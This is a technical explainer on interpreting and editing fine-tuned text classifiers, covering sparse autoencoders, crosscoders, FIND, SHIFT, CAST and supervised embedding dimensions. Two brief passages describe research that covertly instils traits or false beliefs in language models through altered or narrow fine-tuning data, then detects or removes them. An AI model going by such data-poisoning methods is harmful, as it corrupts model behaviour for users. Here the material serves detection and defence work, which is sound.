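The newsgroup score in the last row is the exception, because that network started from the words themselves and produced much better features. Presumably the embedding had discarded information that the task needed. A layer can make a property easier to read, but it cannot recover what its input leaves out. So "fine-tuning only selects" may be true of layers on a fixed embedding largely because they have only the embedding to work with. Yerebakan and colleagues, who also worked with added layers, similarly report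 that their supervised dimensions kept their themes through fine-tuning.

### Reading a fine-tuned classifier with a sparse autoencoder

Someone checking a particular classifier may care more about what its features are now than where they came from. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan et al., 2025) presents a method for this purpose, ClassifSAE, which adapts a sparse autoencoder to a model that has already learned its task.

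1. Run the task's sentences through the classifier. For each sentence, save the predicted label and the activations at one position near the end of the network, where the model has gathered its information about the whole sentence.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild those activations, using only ten active features per sentence.
3. At the same time, train a small classifier to reproduce the model's predictions from a chosen subset of the features. This pushes whatever matters for the task into that subset, while the remaining features help with the rebuilding.
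4. Penalise any feature that is active too often. With a cap of 10% and a batch of 500 sentences, a feature may be active in 50 of them for free. If it is active in 80, the weakest 30 activations add to the training loss.
5. Discard everything outside the subset and treat the features in it, 20 in these experiments, as the model's concepts.

The small classifier learns from the model's predictions rather than the correct labels, so the concepts should also reflect the model's mistakes. Le Bail and colleagues added the cap because a plain autoencoder trained on such a small dataset produced features that were active on a large share of the sentences and strongly correlated with one another.

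They judged the concepts on three measures. Recovery accuracy is the share of sentences whose predicted label stays the same when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones. The ablation effect is the share of predictions that change when one concept is set to zero, counting only sentences where that concept was active. ConceptSim measures how similar the sentences that activate a concept are to each other. A separate network, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs, adjusted for how similar sentences in the dataset are in general.

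Le Bail and colleagues tested seven language models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama with 8 billion, on four datasets covering news topics, film reviews, offensive tweets and the sentiment of tweets. They compared ClassifSAE with a plain sparse autoencoder and three older methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for statistically independent directions, ConceptSHAP looks for a set of concepts that together preserve the model's predictions, and HI-Concept includes the effect of removing a concept in its training objective. Averaging their results over the seven models gives these figures:

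| Method | Recovery accuracy | Ablation effect | ConceptSim | Sentences activating a concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Plain sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

ClassifSAE has the most coherent concepts, and HI-Concept has the concepts that most affect the prediction. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods do not fully reconcile coherence with causal effect. When they enabled the joint classifier and the cap separately, the classifier increased the causal effect and the cap improved ConceptSim.

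The trade-off may arise partly because the measures favour different kinds of concept. In a film-review classifier, removing the concept "this review is positive" would have the greatest effect on predictions. But that concept would merely restate the label, and its ConceptSim would be low because it would be active for about half the reviews, which would have little else in common. ConceptSim favours concepts that are active for a small set of similar sentences, and the cap pushes ClassifSAE towards such concepts. A concept such as sarcasm, which can occur in a review of any film, might have a low ConceptSim even if the model detects it consistently.

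The results for individual models also do not all follow the averages. On Llama, the largest model, ClassifSAE's ablation effect was 17.6% and HI-Concept's only 7.3%, so ClassifSAE was ahead on both measures. Le Bail and colleagues adapted the two largest models, Llama and Mistral, by learning a short sequence of vectors to place before the text, rather than by fine-tuning their weights in the usual sense. The pretrained weights could therefore already compute whatever concepts these two models used for the tasks, which probably makes them the closest cases here to pure reweighting.

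In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting such features by hand. It uses an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which they trained on the activations of a BERT model that sorts news into the same four categories as Das and colleagues' classifier. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which eight can be active for any one word or word piece.

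There are thousands of features, too many to read one by one, so SAEfarer ranks them by how they relate to the classifier's answers. The user picks a predicted label and a true label, for example Business and Sci/Tech. For each feature, the program computes the percentage of the stories activating it that have that combination. If a feature is active in 40 stories, and the model labeled 12 of them Business when they were Sci/Tech, the feature scores 30%. A high score points to a kind of story that the model tends to get wrong.

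Some of the features are much more specific than the labels. One responds to Nintendo consoles, another to discussion of hostages, and another to the first number in a sports score. By contrast, many units in Das and colleagues' classifier had names that nearly restated a category. The sparse autoencoder's features suggest that a news classifier can contain finer distinctions than its labels, at least when it starts from a pretrained model like BERT.

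Feature names fit best when activations are high. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another activated most strongly on text about the space shuttle, but also weakly on the word "shuttled". SAEfarer's ranking counts all activations above zero equally, so these weak cases can distort a feature's score.

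Five doctoral students working on interpretability or explainability tried the tool for 30 minutes each. They generally found the rankings helpful but wanted to see whole articles, partly because some apparent errors might have been mistakes in the dataset's labels. Some doubted the autoencoder's quality because certain features had no clear meaning or did not respond as expected to new text. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the rankings show only correlation. A feature can be common in misclassified stories without causing the errors, and testing whether it does cause them would require an ablation like Le Bail and colleagues'.

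### Comparing the two models directly

ClassifSAE and SAEfarer both start from the finished classifier, so neither can show whether the hostage feature, say, was in BERT all along. One could train a separate autoencoder on each version, but someone would then have to match thousands of features across two dictionaries. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by learning a single dictionary for both models. If fⱼ is the activation of feature j on a text, pⱼ its vector in the pretrained model and cⱼ its vector in the fine-tuned one, the crosscoder rebuilds the two sets of activations as

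pretrained ≈ Σ fⱼpⱼ and fine-tuned ≈ Σ fⱼcⱼ

plus a constant for each. The activation fⱼ is the same in both sums and only the vectors differ. Comparing their lengths should therefore show where the feature lives:

Δⱼ = ½ × (1 + (|cⱼ| − |pⱼ|) / max(|cⱼ|, |pⱼ|))

A value near 0.5 means both models use the feature about equally. A value of 1 means pⱼ has length zero, so the feature appears to exist only in the fine-tuned model.

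*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a score of 1 can mislead. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(|pⱼ| + |cⱼ|), which has two side effects.

One error is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty erases a feature that is weak in the pretrained model. Suppose fⱼ is 1 and the penalty is 1 per unit of length. If a feature's real vector has length L, the length that minimises squared error plus penalty is L − 0.5, or zero if L is below 0.5. A feature whose real length is 0.4 before fine-tuning and 2 afterwards will therefore be given lengths of 0 and 1.5. Its Δ is then 1, so fine-tuning appears to have created the feature, although it only made it five times stronger.

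The other side effect is latent decoupling. Suppose both models share a feature, with a vector of length 1 in each. If the crosscoder stores it as a single dictionary entry, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The crosscoder could also split it into two entries that are active on the same texts, one with a vector only for the pretrained model and one with a vector only for the fine-tuned model. The total is still 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the single entry, and a shared feature can look like one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

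To find out how often this happens, Minder and colleagues took features that appeared to exist only in the fine-tuned model and measured how well each could account for the pretrained model's activations. They tested the middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 before and after its training as a chat assistant. Most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model had one of the two problems.

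Their remedy drops the penalty on length and instead allows only a fixed number of active features, averaged over a batch of texts. A split feature now counts twice toward that number, and nothing directly pushes weak vectors to shrink. With this change, the features that looked exclusive to the chat model showed almost no sign of either problem. They included features for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

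These are the best candidates for features that fine-tuning has created. A model trained only to continue text plausibly has little use for a refusal feature. Some of the other chat features concern the markers that separate turns in a conversation, which would have had little purpose before chat training. However, the check looks for each feature in the direction it has in the chat model, so it could miss an older version that had a different direction. Minder and colleagues say there is still no conclusive evidence for the common view that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing abilities. They also found that activations were generally larger in the chat model, which they interpret as amplification of what the two models share.

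A much simpler comparison is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) did this for 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on narrow topics, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran 10,000 unrelated texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five token positions.

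These average differences revealed a surprising amount about the fine-tuning data. When the researchers translated them into words, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to that data. One model had trained only on lists of numbers meant to make it prefer cats, and its difference still produced *cat*, *tiger* and *kitty*. An automated investigator that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject of fine-tuning in 91% of cases. Without the results, it did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

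The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a bias toward baking in all contexts can reduce the model's errors. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with the original model's values. The models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, although some models then learned the intended facts less well. Broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace.

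Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector d to the activations h on every text. Ignoring any rescaling between layers, a unit in the next layer that computed w·h + b now computes w·h + (b + w·d). Only the bias has changed, so the unit still ranks its inputs in the same order, as the toy sports unit did. A constant difference therefore neither adds a feature nor sharpens an existing one.

None of these 33 models was a text classifier. A classifier may behave differently because its training texts carry different labels, even though they share a source. In a smoking classifier fine-tuned only on radiology reports, the common shift would probably reflect radiology in general, since the data include both smokers and non-smokers. Subtracting the activations could then reveal which hospital archive the texts came from, but not how the classifier tells the two groups apart.

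## Can people correct a trained network by removing features?

People have corrected small text classifiers by switching off features they judged irrelevant. This works best when the unwanted information is in separate features. When one feature mixes useful and harmful patterns, people tend to leave it on, and in one experiment their choices made a biased classifier more biased. Sparse autoencoders can separate such mixtures well enough to remove most of a gender shortcut from a small language model. However, retraining the whole network may restore removed information.

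### How FIND disables a feature

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) developed *FIND* ("Feature Investigation and Disabling") to address problems that nobody foresaw when collecting the training data. Earlier tools retrained the network on people's corrections to individual predictions, but many local corrections can together make the classifier worse. With FIND, people judge the network's features instead.

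The main experiments used convolutional networks like the ones Jacovi and colleagues studied, with ten filters each for phrases of two, three and four words. Max-pooling keeps one number per filter, so each text becomes a list of 30 features, f. The last layer turns this list into a probability for each class:

p = softmax(Wf + b)

W contains a weight for each pair of class and feature, and b contains a constant for each class. Softmax raises e to the power of each class's score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so the probabilities add up to 1. FIND then works in five steps.

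1. Trace each feature back to the words behind it. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides a unit's value among its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed. For the filter that scored "is not useful" at 2.86, and ignoring any bias, the relevance scores would be 2.30 for *is*, −3.40 for *not* and 3.96 for *useful*.
2. Draw a word cloud for each feature. It shows the phrases that max-pooling selected from the training texts, with larger type for phrases that activate the feature more strongly.
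3. Ask ten crowd workers which class the cloud fits, and let them answer "it could be either". If the majority does not choose the class that the feature supports according to W, mark the feature for removal.
4. Multiply W, entry by entry, by a mask Q of ones and zeros, which gives p = softmax((W ⊙ Q)f + b). A column of zeros in Q disconnects that feature from every class.
5. Retrain W and b on the original training data, leaving the mask and all earlier layers unchanged.

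Suppose a smoking classifier has one feature for tobacco words and another for a clinic's name. The tobacco feature has weights of 2 for "smoker" and −2 for "non-smoker", and the clinic feature has weights of 1.5 and −1.5. A report from the clinic that never mentions tobacco has feature values f = (0, 1), so the two classes score 1.5 and −1.5 and the probability of "smoker" is about 0.95. With the clinic feature disabled, both scores are 0 and the probability is 0.5. Retraining can then adjust the constants so that "non-smoker" is the more likely class for reports without tobacco words.

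### Can people tell which features matter?

The first experiment tested the word clouds. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, or 100 Amazon reviews from four product categories, so that some features would be useful and others would overfit. Crowd workers judged how well each feature's cloud fitted the class the network used it for. The researchers ranked the 30 features by the average score from these answers and disabled them in groups of ten.

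They also tried this with bidirectional LSTMs, which again had 30 features. The table shows macro F1, which weights every class equally, averaged over three networks.

| Features disabled | Yelp, convolutional | Amazon, convolutional | Yelp, LSTM | Amazon, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 0.820 |
| Best-rated ten | 0.676 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.801 |
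| Worst-rated ten | 0.743 | 0.821 | 0.793 | 0.817 |
| Best-rated and middle ten | 0.599 | 0.556 | 0.763 | 0.734 |

In the convolutional networks, people's ratings of the features predicted well how much removing them would hurt performance. Removing the best-rated features hurt most on both datasets. The evidence that removing bad features helps is weaker. Doing so raised the Yelp score by 0.011, but scores varied by about 0.04 between runs, and it slightly lowered the Amazon score.

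A feature could also get a low rating even though it responded to meaningful phrases. Some workers read one of the worst-rated Yelp word clouds as positive, but the network used that feature as evidence for a negative review. The feature's weight may have had the wrong sign, which FIND cannot reverse because it can only remove features.

The ratings were less useful for the LSTMs. An LSTM feature can be negative as well as positive, so each one had two word clouds, one made from the three words in each training text that raised it most and the other from the three that lowered it most. On Yelp, removing the ten best-rated features made almost no difference, and removing the middle ten did more harm. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suspect that the clouds did not describe the features accurately. That seems likely, since the clouds leave out each word's context.

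The LSTM features were also redundant. On Yelp, removing any two of the three groups, 20 features in all, lowered macro F1 by less than 0.04. If several features carry the same information, removing one changes little, even if people understand it perfectly.

### Gender bias

The second experiment began with 3,832 biographies of surgeons and nurses. Because the two occupations have different proportions of men and women, classifiers often learn to use gender, and misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. The researchers measured this by comparing the error rate for each gender with the overall rate:

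false-positive gap = |FPR − FPR(men)| + |FPR − FPR(women)|

The false-positive rate (FPR) here is the share of surgeons that the network labels as nurses. If the network mislabels 5% of surgeons overall, but 2% of the men and 20% of the women, the gap is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way from the share of nurses labelled as surgeons.

A second dataset contained tweets labelled as abusive or not abusive. Classifiers trained on it tend to label harmless texts about women as abusive. For both datasets, crowd workers were instructed not to treat gender words as evidence for either class.

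| | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, crowd | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, strict rule | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Tweets, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Tweets, crowd | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
| Tweets, strict rule | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

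On the biographies, disabling the features the crowd rejected more than halved the false-negative gap and reduced the false-positive gap by about a third. The crowd kept features for phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which relate to the occupations but also contain gender words. A single annotator then applied a stricter rule, disabling every feature whose prominent phrases included a gender word. The choice of features evidently mattered more here than the number, because the stricter rule removed hardly any more features than the crowd had but reduced both gaps further, with almost no additional loss of accuracy.

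On the tweets, the crowd workers' choices increased the false-positive gap by nearly a third. Many features in these networks responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, such as "these girls are terrible". The workers kept these features, which was reasonable because the phrases are abusive. Removing 12 other features and retraining on the same biased tweets probably gave the remaining gendered features more influence, but this is a guess that would be hard to prove from these results.

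The strict rule brought both gaps below their original values, but only by about as much as the results varied between runs. It also removed 18 of the 30 features and lowered macro F1 by four points.

The researchers then tested the tweet classifiers on Wikipedia comments. The crowd's choices increased the bias there too. The strict rule lowered macro F1 by about one point and left the false-positive gap close to its original value. These results are weak evidence either way, because the original networks had an F1 of only 0.179 on abusive comments and so hardly detected abuse.

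### Moving to a new dataset

In the third experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues looked at features that are useful in the training data but not elsewhere. They trained networks on 863 newsgroup posts to tell Christianity from atheism. Many of the prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as *Keith*, *Gregg* and *Schneider*. The crowd disabled 14.33 of the 30 features on average. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on other newsgroup posts, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects.

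Within the newsgroups, the name *Keith* is good evidence of atheism, so testing on more newsgroup posts would support keeping the feature. But a person can see that the name will be useless on other websites without needing labelled pages from them, which is probably the best argument for involving people.

The benefit was much smaller for networks trained on 3,000 reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, because most of their features were already relevant. The crowd disabled six features, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which often appear in positive reviews. Macro F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on mixed products, but fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing.

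### Removing sparse autoencoder features

FIND takes more human work in larger networks. BERT has 768 features before its last layer, so collecting ten answers for each would take 7,680 answers, compared with 300 for a network with 30 features. Disabling a polysemantic feature removes its useful patterns along with the harmful ones.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues instead suggested disabling BERT's attention heads, which move information between words. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes some later success with disabling heads. In one case, removing heads associated with countries made a model worse at geography questions but not at other kinds. However, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) considered attention heads generally polysemantic too, and removed sparse autoencoder features instead.

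SHIFT starts by estimating how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy. Setting a feature to zero and measuring the change would give the exact answer, but this is slow to do for every feature. A simple approximation multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with that activation. If the activation is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, setting the feature to zero should lower the score by about 0.6. SHIFT uses a more accurate version that averages gradients at ten points. A person then inspects only the features with large effects, and the program sets the irrelevant ones to zero. Retraining the classifier afterwards is optional.

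Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies of professors and nurses, using a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels could not show whether the classifier was supposed to learn profession or gender. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On these data, a classifier that used only gender would have 100% accuracy for gender and 50% for profession. Its profession accuracy on the worst group, such as male nurses, would be zero.

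The estimates picked out 67 features. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each one and the words it promoted, and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession.

| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 SAE features removed using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
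| 55 hidden units removed using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining, the edited classifier was nearly as good as one trained on balanced data. The researchers gave up on judging hidden units by hand because almost none were interpretable, and even units chosen with the help of balanced labels worked much less well than the autoencoder's features. This supports the idea that the autoencoder had separated gender from profession better than the hidden units did.

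However, the researchers judged the features themselves, knowing that gender was the problem. SHIFT does not require anyone to know the shortcut in advance, but this experiment does not show how well a person without that knowledge would do. FIND was a harder test in that respect because it used crowd workers.

Later work has automated the test in order to compare autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025) scores an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

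S = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (ideal accuracy − original accuracy)

For the profession figures above, this ratio is 26.6/31.1, or about 0.86, for SHIFT without retraining and about 0.44 for the hidden units. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that the automated version finds features by training a probe to predict the unwanted signal. It therefore needs gender labels, which SHIFT itself was designed to avoid.

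SHIFT's first step also guards against removing a pattern the classifier never used, an easy mistake to make when inspecting a dataset. *UNMASK* (2026) demonstrates the problem with BERT and the related model RoBERTa. A language model proposes surface patterns, a statistical test keeps those associated with a label, and small edits to the texts then show whether removing a pattern changes the prediction. BERT used some patterns associated with contradiction that RoBERTa did not use, although both had the same patterns available. For sentiment, the procedure found no patterns that the classifiers used, and trying to remove the merely correlated ones didn't help.

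### What an autoencoder leaves behind

Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and in Pythia-70M they missed 1% to 15% of the variance. SHIFT leaves this uninterpreted remainder in the model, where it could still carry some gender information. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped a classifier for the same kind of biographies and found that some of these remainders affected the classifier's decisions.

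Features can also overlap, so removing one can affect another. Suppose two features have vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.3, and the first has an activation of 3. Subtracting the first feature's contribution also lowers the network's activations along the second feature's direction by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Removing "female" could weaken "nurse" if their vectors point in similar directions. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) reduces this problem by fine-tuning a language model around a fixed autoencoder, with a penalty that pushes the features towards right angles. Performance on the target dataset stayed the same, and the researchers could swap one concept for another with less effect on the rest.

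### Removing features during fine-tuning

FIND and SHIFT correct a classifier after it has learned a shortcut. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes an unwanted concept from the activations during fine-tuning to stop the model from learning the shortcut. If v is a vector of length 1 for the concept and h is the activation vector, the layers above receive h − (h·v)v. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), they receive (0, 4). Those layers cannot learn to use the first coordinate, because it is always zero.

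Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, applied a related method, CAST, to classifiers that read hospital discharge notes and predicted whether a patient would die within 30 days. They wanted to stop the classifiers from relying on templates, separators and other formatting. Google's language model Gemini labelled each autoencoder feature three times, using the ten passages that activated it most. The researchers suppressed a feature only if all three labels described it as an artefact unrelated to mortality. CAST subtracts the contributions of these features at one layer and trains the layers above.

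The researchers compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning and with deleting the artefacts from the notes. The table gives F1 scores for two networks, with the autoencoder at layer 8 or layer 11. TopK and Matryoshka are two types of autoencoder. The researchers used validation data to choose the probability above which each classifier predicts death.

| Network and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artefacts deleted from notes | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
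|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.261 | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.292 |
| ClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.294 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.293 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.279 | 0.284 | 0.309 | 0.307 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.329 | 0.324 | 0.341 | 0.276 |

CAST did better than ordinary fine-tuning in six of eight cases, but better than deleting the text in only four. With a fixed cut-off of 0.5, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning in all eight. The choice of features seems to matter. When Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artefact features and mortality-related features in ClinicalBERT, blocking the artefact features improved its performance, while blocking the mortality-related ones made it worse.

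However, all the notes came from one institution. Ignoring a hospital's templates is useful mainly because other hospitals use different ones, so the experiment did not test CAST where it should help most. The labels also came from a language model rather than clinicians, and some apparent formatting could carry real medical information.

The method in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) lets a person intervene even earlier, before a chat model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It uses autoencoder features to find concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones, and the user chooses which concepts the model should not learn. One option is to subtract a concept's score from the reward. If an answer has a reward of 2 and a cheerfulness score of 1.5, a full subtraction leaves 0.5, so the model is no longer rewarded for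 cheerfulness. In tests, the researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model unwanted traits by altering 5% of the training data. Subtracting the score and most of the other interventions substantially reduced those traits, but filtering out individual words or word pieces was less reliable for diffuse traits.

### Can removed information return?

Retraining can restore removed information in two ways. Suppose two features both respond to feminine pronouns, and each adds 1 to the score for "nurse". Deleting one reduces the total from 2 to 1, but retraining can bring it back to 2 by doubling the other's weight. If the earlier layers can also change, retraining can build a new feature for the same information.

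FIND keeps the earlier layers fixed, so retraining can change the later weights but cannot create new features. The same is true of retraining SHIFT's linear classifier. In the biography experiment, the classifier was retrained on data where gender still predicted the label perfectly, yet the share of its predictions that matched gender fell slightly, from 54.0% to 52.0%, so the shortcut did not return to its decisions there. A probe trained to detect gender in the edited activations would show whether the information was still present but unused.

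Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether a network relearns a removed concept when the rest of the network can change. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked its units by how differently they responded to place names and to other words, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained the model. The F1 score across all kinds of name fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the training data and 0.928 after eight.

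After retraining, the strongest response to place names also moved from layer 6, the last layer, to layer 4. Units that began responding to place names had often responded to something similar before. One unit's top words originally included *Bronze* and *Egyptian*. After two passes they included *Damascus* and *Palestinian*, and after eight they included *Bronze*, *Egyptian*, *Maltese* and *Malaysian*.

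This was a much harsher edit than those in FIND or SHIFT. Removing half the units made the model worse at recognizing every kind of name, and the task required it to recover place names. A profession classifier does not need gender in the same way, although using gender can still help it fit biased training data. The results for DistilGPT2, another small model, also raise doubts about the ranking, because the selected units were apparently less important to that model than random ones. Removing the units most associated with place names lowered its F1 from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

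Still, the DistilBERT result is a good reason to re-inspect a corrected classifier after any further training. Lo and colleagues suggest that people may need to repeat their edits during retraining to keep a concept from reappearing in earlier layers. CAST keeps its subtraction in place throughout, but the layers above can still learn from any traces of the artefacts that the autoencoder missed.

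The same adaptability can also make a concept easier to control. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) fine-tuned a language model so that 16 of the 3,072 coordinates in its activations indicated which of several chosen concepts the next text required. The model came to rely on these coordinates, and changing them changed what it wrote. Its other representations of the same concepts became redundant and gradually faded. Choosing a feature's location before training may therefore leave fewer copies to find when the feature needs correcting.

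## How is a supervised dimension built, and how well does it work?

To build a supervised dimension, a person labels some words as inside or outside a concept, and a logistic regression is trained to separate the embeddings of the two groups. For concrete concepts such as smoking, the words it ranks highest look right. It is less clear how well the method works with only a few keywords, because the only accuracy figures from 2020 come from classifiers that each used over a thousand labelled words.

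### Labelling words in rounds

Yerebakan and colleagues used fastText embeddings, which come from a large crawl of the web. They kept the top 250,000 words, scaled every vector to length 1 and trained each dimension in five steps:

1. Choose a few words that belong to the concept. These are the positive examples.
2. Draw random words from the vocabulary as negative examples.
3. Train a logistic regression to separate the two groups.
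4. Score every other word and sort the vocabulary by score.
5. Have an expert label the top-scoring words as positive or negative, then train again. Repeat this for a few rounds.

For a word with vector x, the score is

p = σ(w·x + b)

and training looks for the weights w and bias b that minimise

−Σ [2y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a positive word and 0 for a negative one. The factor of 2 makes a mistake on a positive word cost twice as much as a mistake on a negative one.

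The later rounds matter because random negatives are too easy. A classifier that has to separate *pneumonia* and *cancer* from words like *apple* only needs to recognise medical vocabulary, so *lung*, *liver* and *diagnosis* will probably also score highly. In Yerebakan and colleagues' illustrative example, these three words are labelled negative, which narrows the concept to medical conditions. The highest-scoring words are then *AIDS*, *Pneumonia*, *Cancer* and *Hypertension*.

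Random negatives are also occasionally mislabeled. If 500 of the 250,000 words belong to the concept, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about two of them. So few wrong labels should do little harm, and an expert can correct them.

The scores depend on how many random negatives are drawn, even though they look like probabilities. In the example, *AIDS* scores 0.984, which is odds of about 61 to 1. Doubling the number of random negatives would roughly halve those odds and lower the score to about 0.97, although neither the word nor the concept has changed, so the order of the words is more informative than their scores.

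### Why the accepted words form a cap

Every word vector has length 1, so w·x equals |w| cos θ, where |w| is the length of the weight vector and θ is the angle between it and the word. A word scores above one half when w·x + b is positive, which means

cos θ > −b / |w|

The toy sports unit has weights of length 6 and a bias of −3, so the right-hand side is 0.5. This gives the 60-degree cap described earlier, centred on w.

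The labels control the position and width of the cap. Adding positive words moves its centre towards them, while adding negative words moves it away or shrinks the cap. Giving positive words double weight also widens the cap, because it raises the bias by roughly log 2, or 0.69. For example, a bias of −3 becomes −2.31, and the cap grows from 60 to about 67 degrees.

A cap with a radius of 60 degrees contains a tiny fraction of the directions in 300 dimensions, because almost all of them are nearly at right angles to its centre. A random direction would fall inside the cap about once in 10²⁰ tries. Words share a cap because the embeddings have already placed them close together, so a supervised dimension relies heavily on groupings that existed before anyone labelled a word.

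A cap also has only one centre, so it fits a concept with several separate parts poorly. If a doctor wants one smoking dimension to cover both *cigarette* and *emphysema*, whose vectors are 80 degrees apart, the smallest cap that contains both is centred halfway between them and has a radius of 40 degrees. It also contains every other word within 40 degrees of that midpoint, whether or not the word relates to smoking. Two narrower dimensions, one for tobacco and one for lung disease, would avoid this.

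### How accurate are the word lists?

Yerebakan and colleagues tested 30 classifiers on a held-out 10% of the labelled words. The F1 score was 0.9102 when micro-averaged, which pools the decisions of all the classifiers, and 0.8775 when macro-averaged, which gives each classifier equal weight. The lower macro average suggests the classifiers with fewer labelled words did somewhat worse.

The classifiers had on average about 1,090 positive and 526 negative words each (32,686 and 15,774 in total), so these figures do not show how well a classifier learns from a few keywords. The mix of labels also makes a high F1 easy to reach. About 67% of the labelled words are positive, so if the held-out words have the same mix, a program that accepts all of them has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.81. The classifiers' F1 of 0.91 is clearly better, but only by about 0.10.

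The held-out words came from the same pool as the training words. Experts mostly label words that an earlier version of the classifier ranked highly, so a relevant word that always scored low was probably never tested. The pool may also contain variants of a single word, since the example list for medical conditions has both *Pneumonia* and *pneumonia*, and both *Effusion* and *effusion*. If one variant is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier hardly needs to generalise. The negative examples make the test harder in one respect, though, because a word such as *lung* is much closer to the concept than a random word.

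Someone who wants to use the classifier to build a dictionary needs to know how it does on the whole vocabulary, where even a small error rate can produce many wrong entries. Suppose 1,000 words in a vocabulary of 250,000 belong to a concept. If the classifier finds 900 of them and wrongly accepts 1% of the other 249,000, the dictionary has 2,490 wrong entries and only 27% of its entries are correct. One could estimate the dictionary's accuracy by sampling words from the whole vocabulary at several score levels and having someone label them without seeing the scores.

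### How many keywords are enough?

In a 300-dimensional embedding, a flat boundary can separate almost any 301 points, however they are labeled. A classifier can therefore perfectly separate three smoking words from 200 random words without finding a meaningful direction.

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, ran into this problem with people's ratings of words. They looked for a direction along which the positions of words matched the ratings, such as ratings of how dangerous animals are. They found a perfect fit every time, even after they made the ratings meaningless by shuffling them among the words. Directions fitted only to the real ratings ranked new words little better than chance.

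Logistic regression has some protection if training penalises long weight vectors, as the software Yerebakan and colleagues used does by default. The penalty makes the weight vector w a weighted sum of the labelled words' vectors, with positive words added and negative ones subtracted. With three keywords and many random negatives, w should therefore point roughly from the average random word towards the average keyword. The top of the list will then be mostly the keywords' neighbours, a sensible result, but little more than a search for similar words would give.

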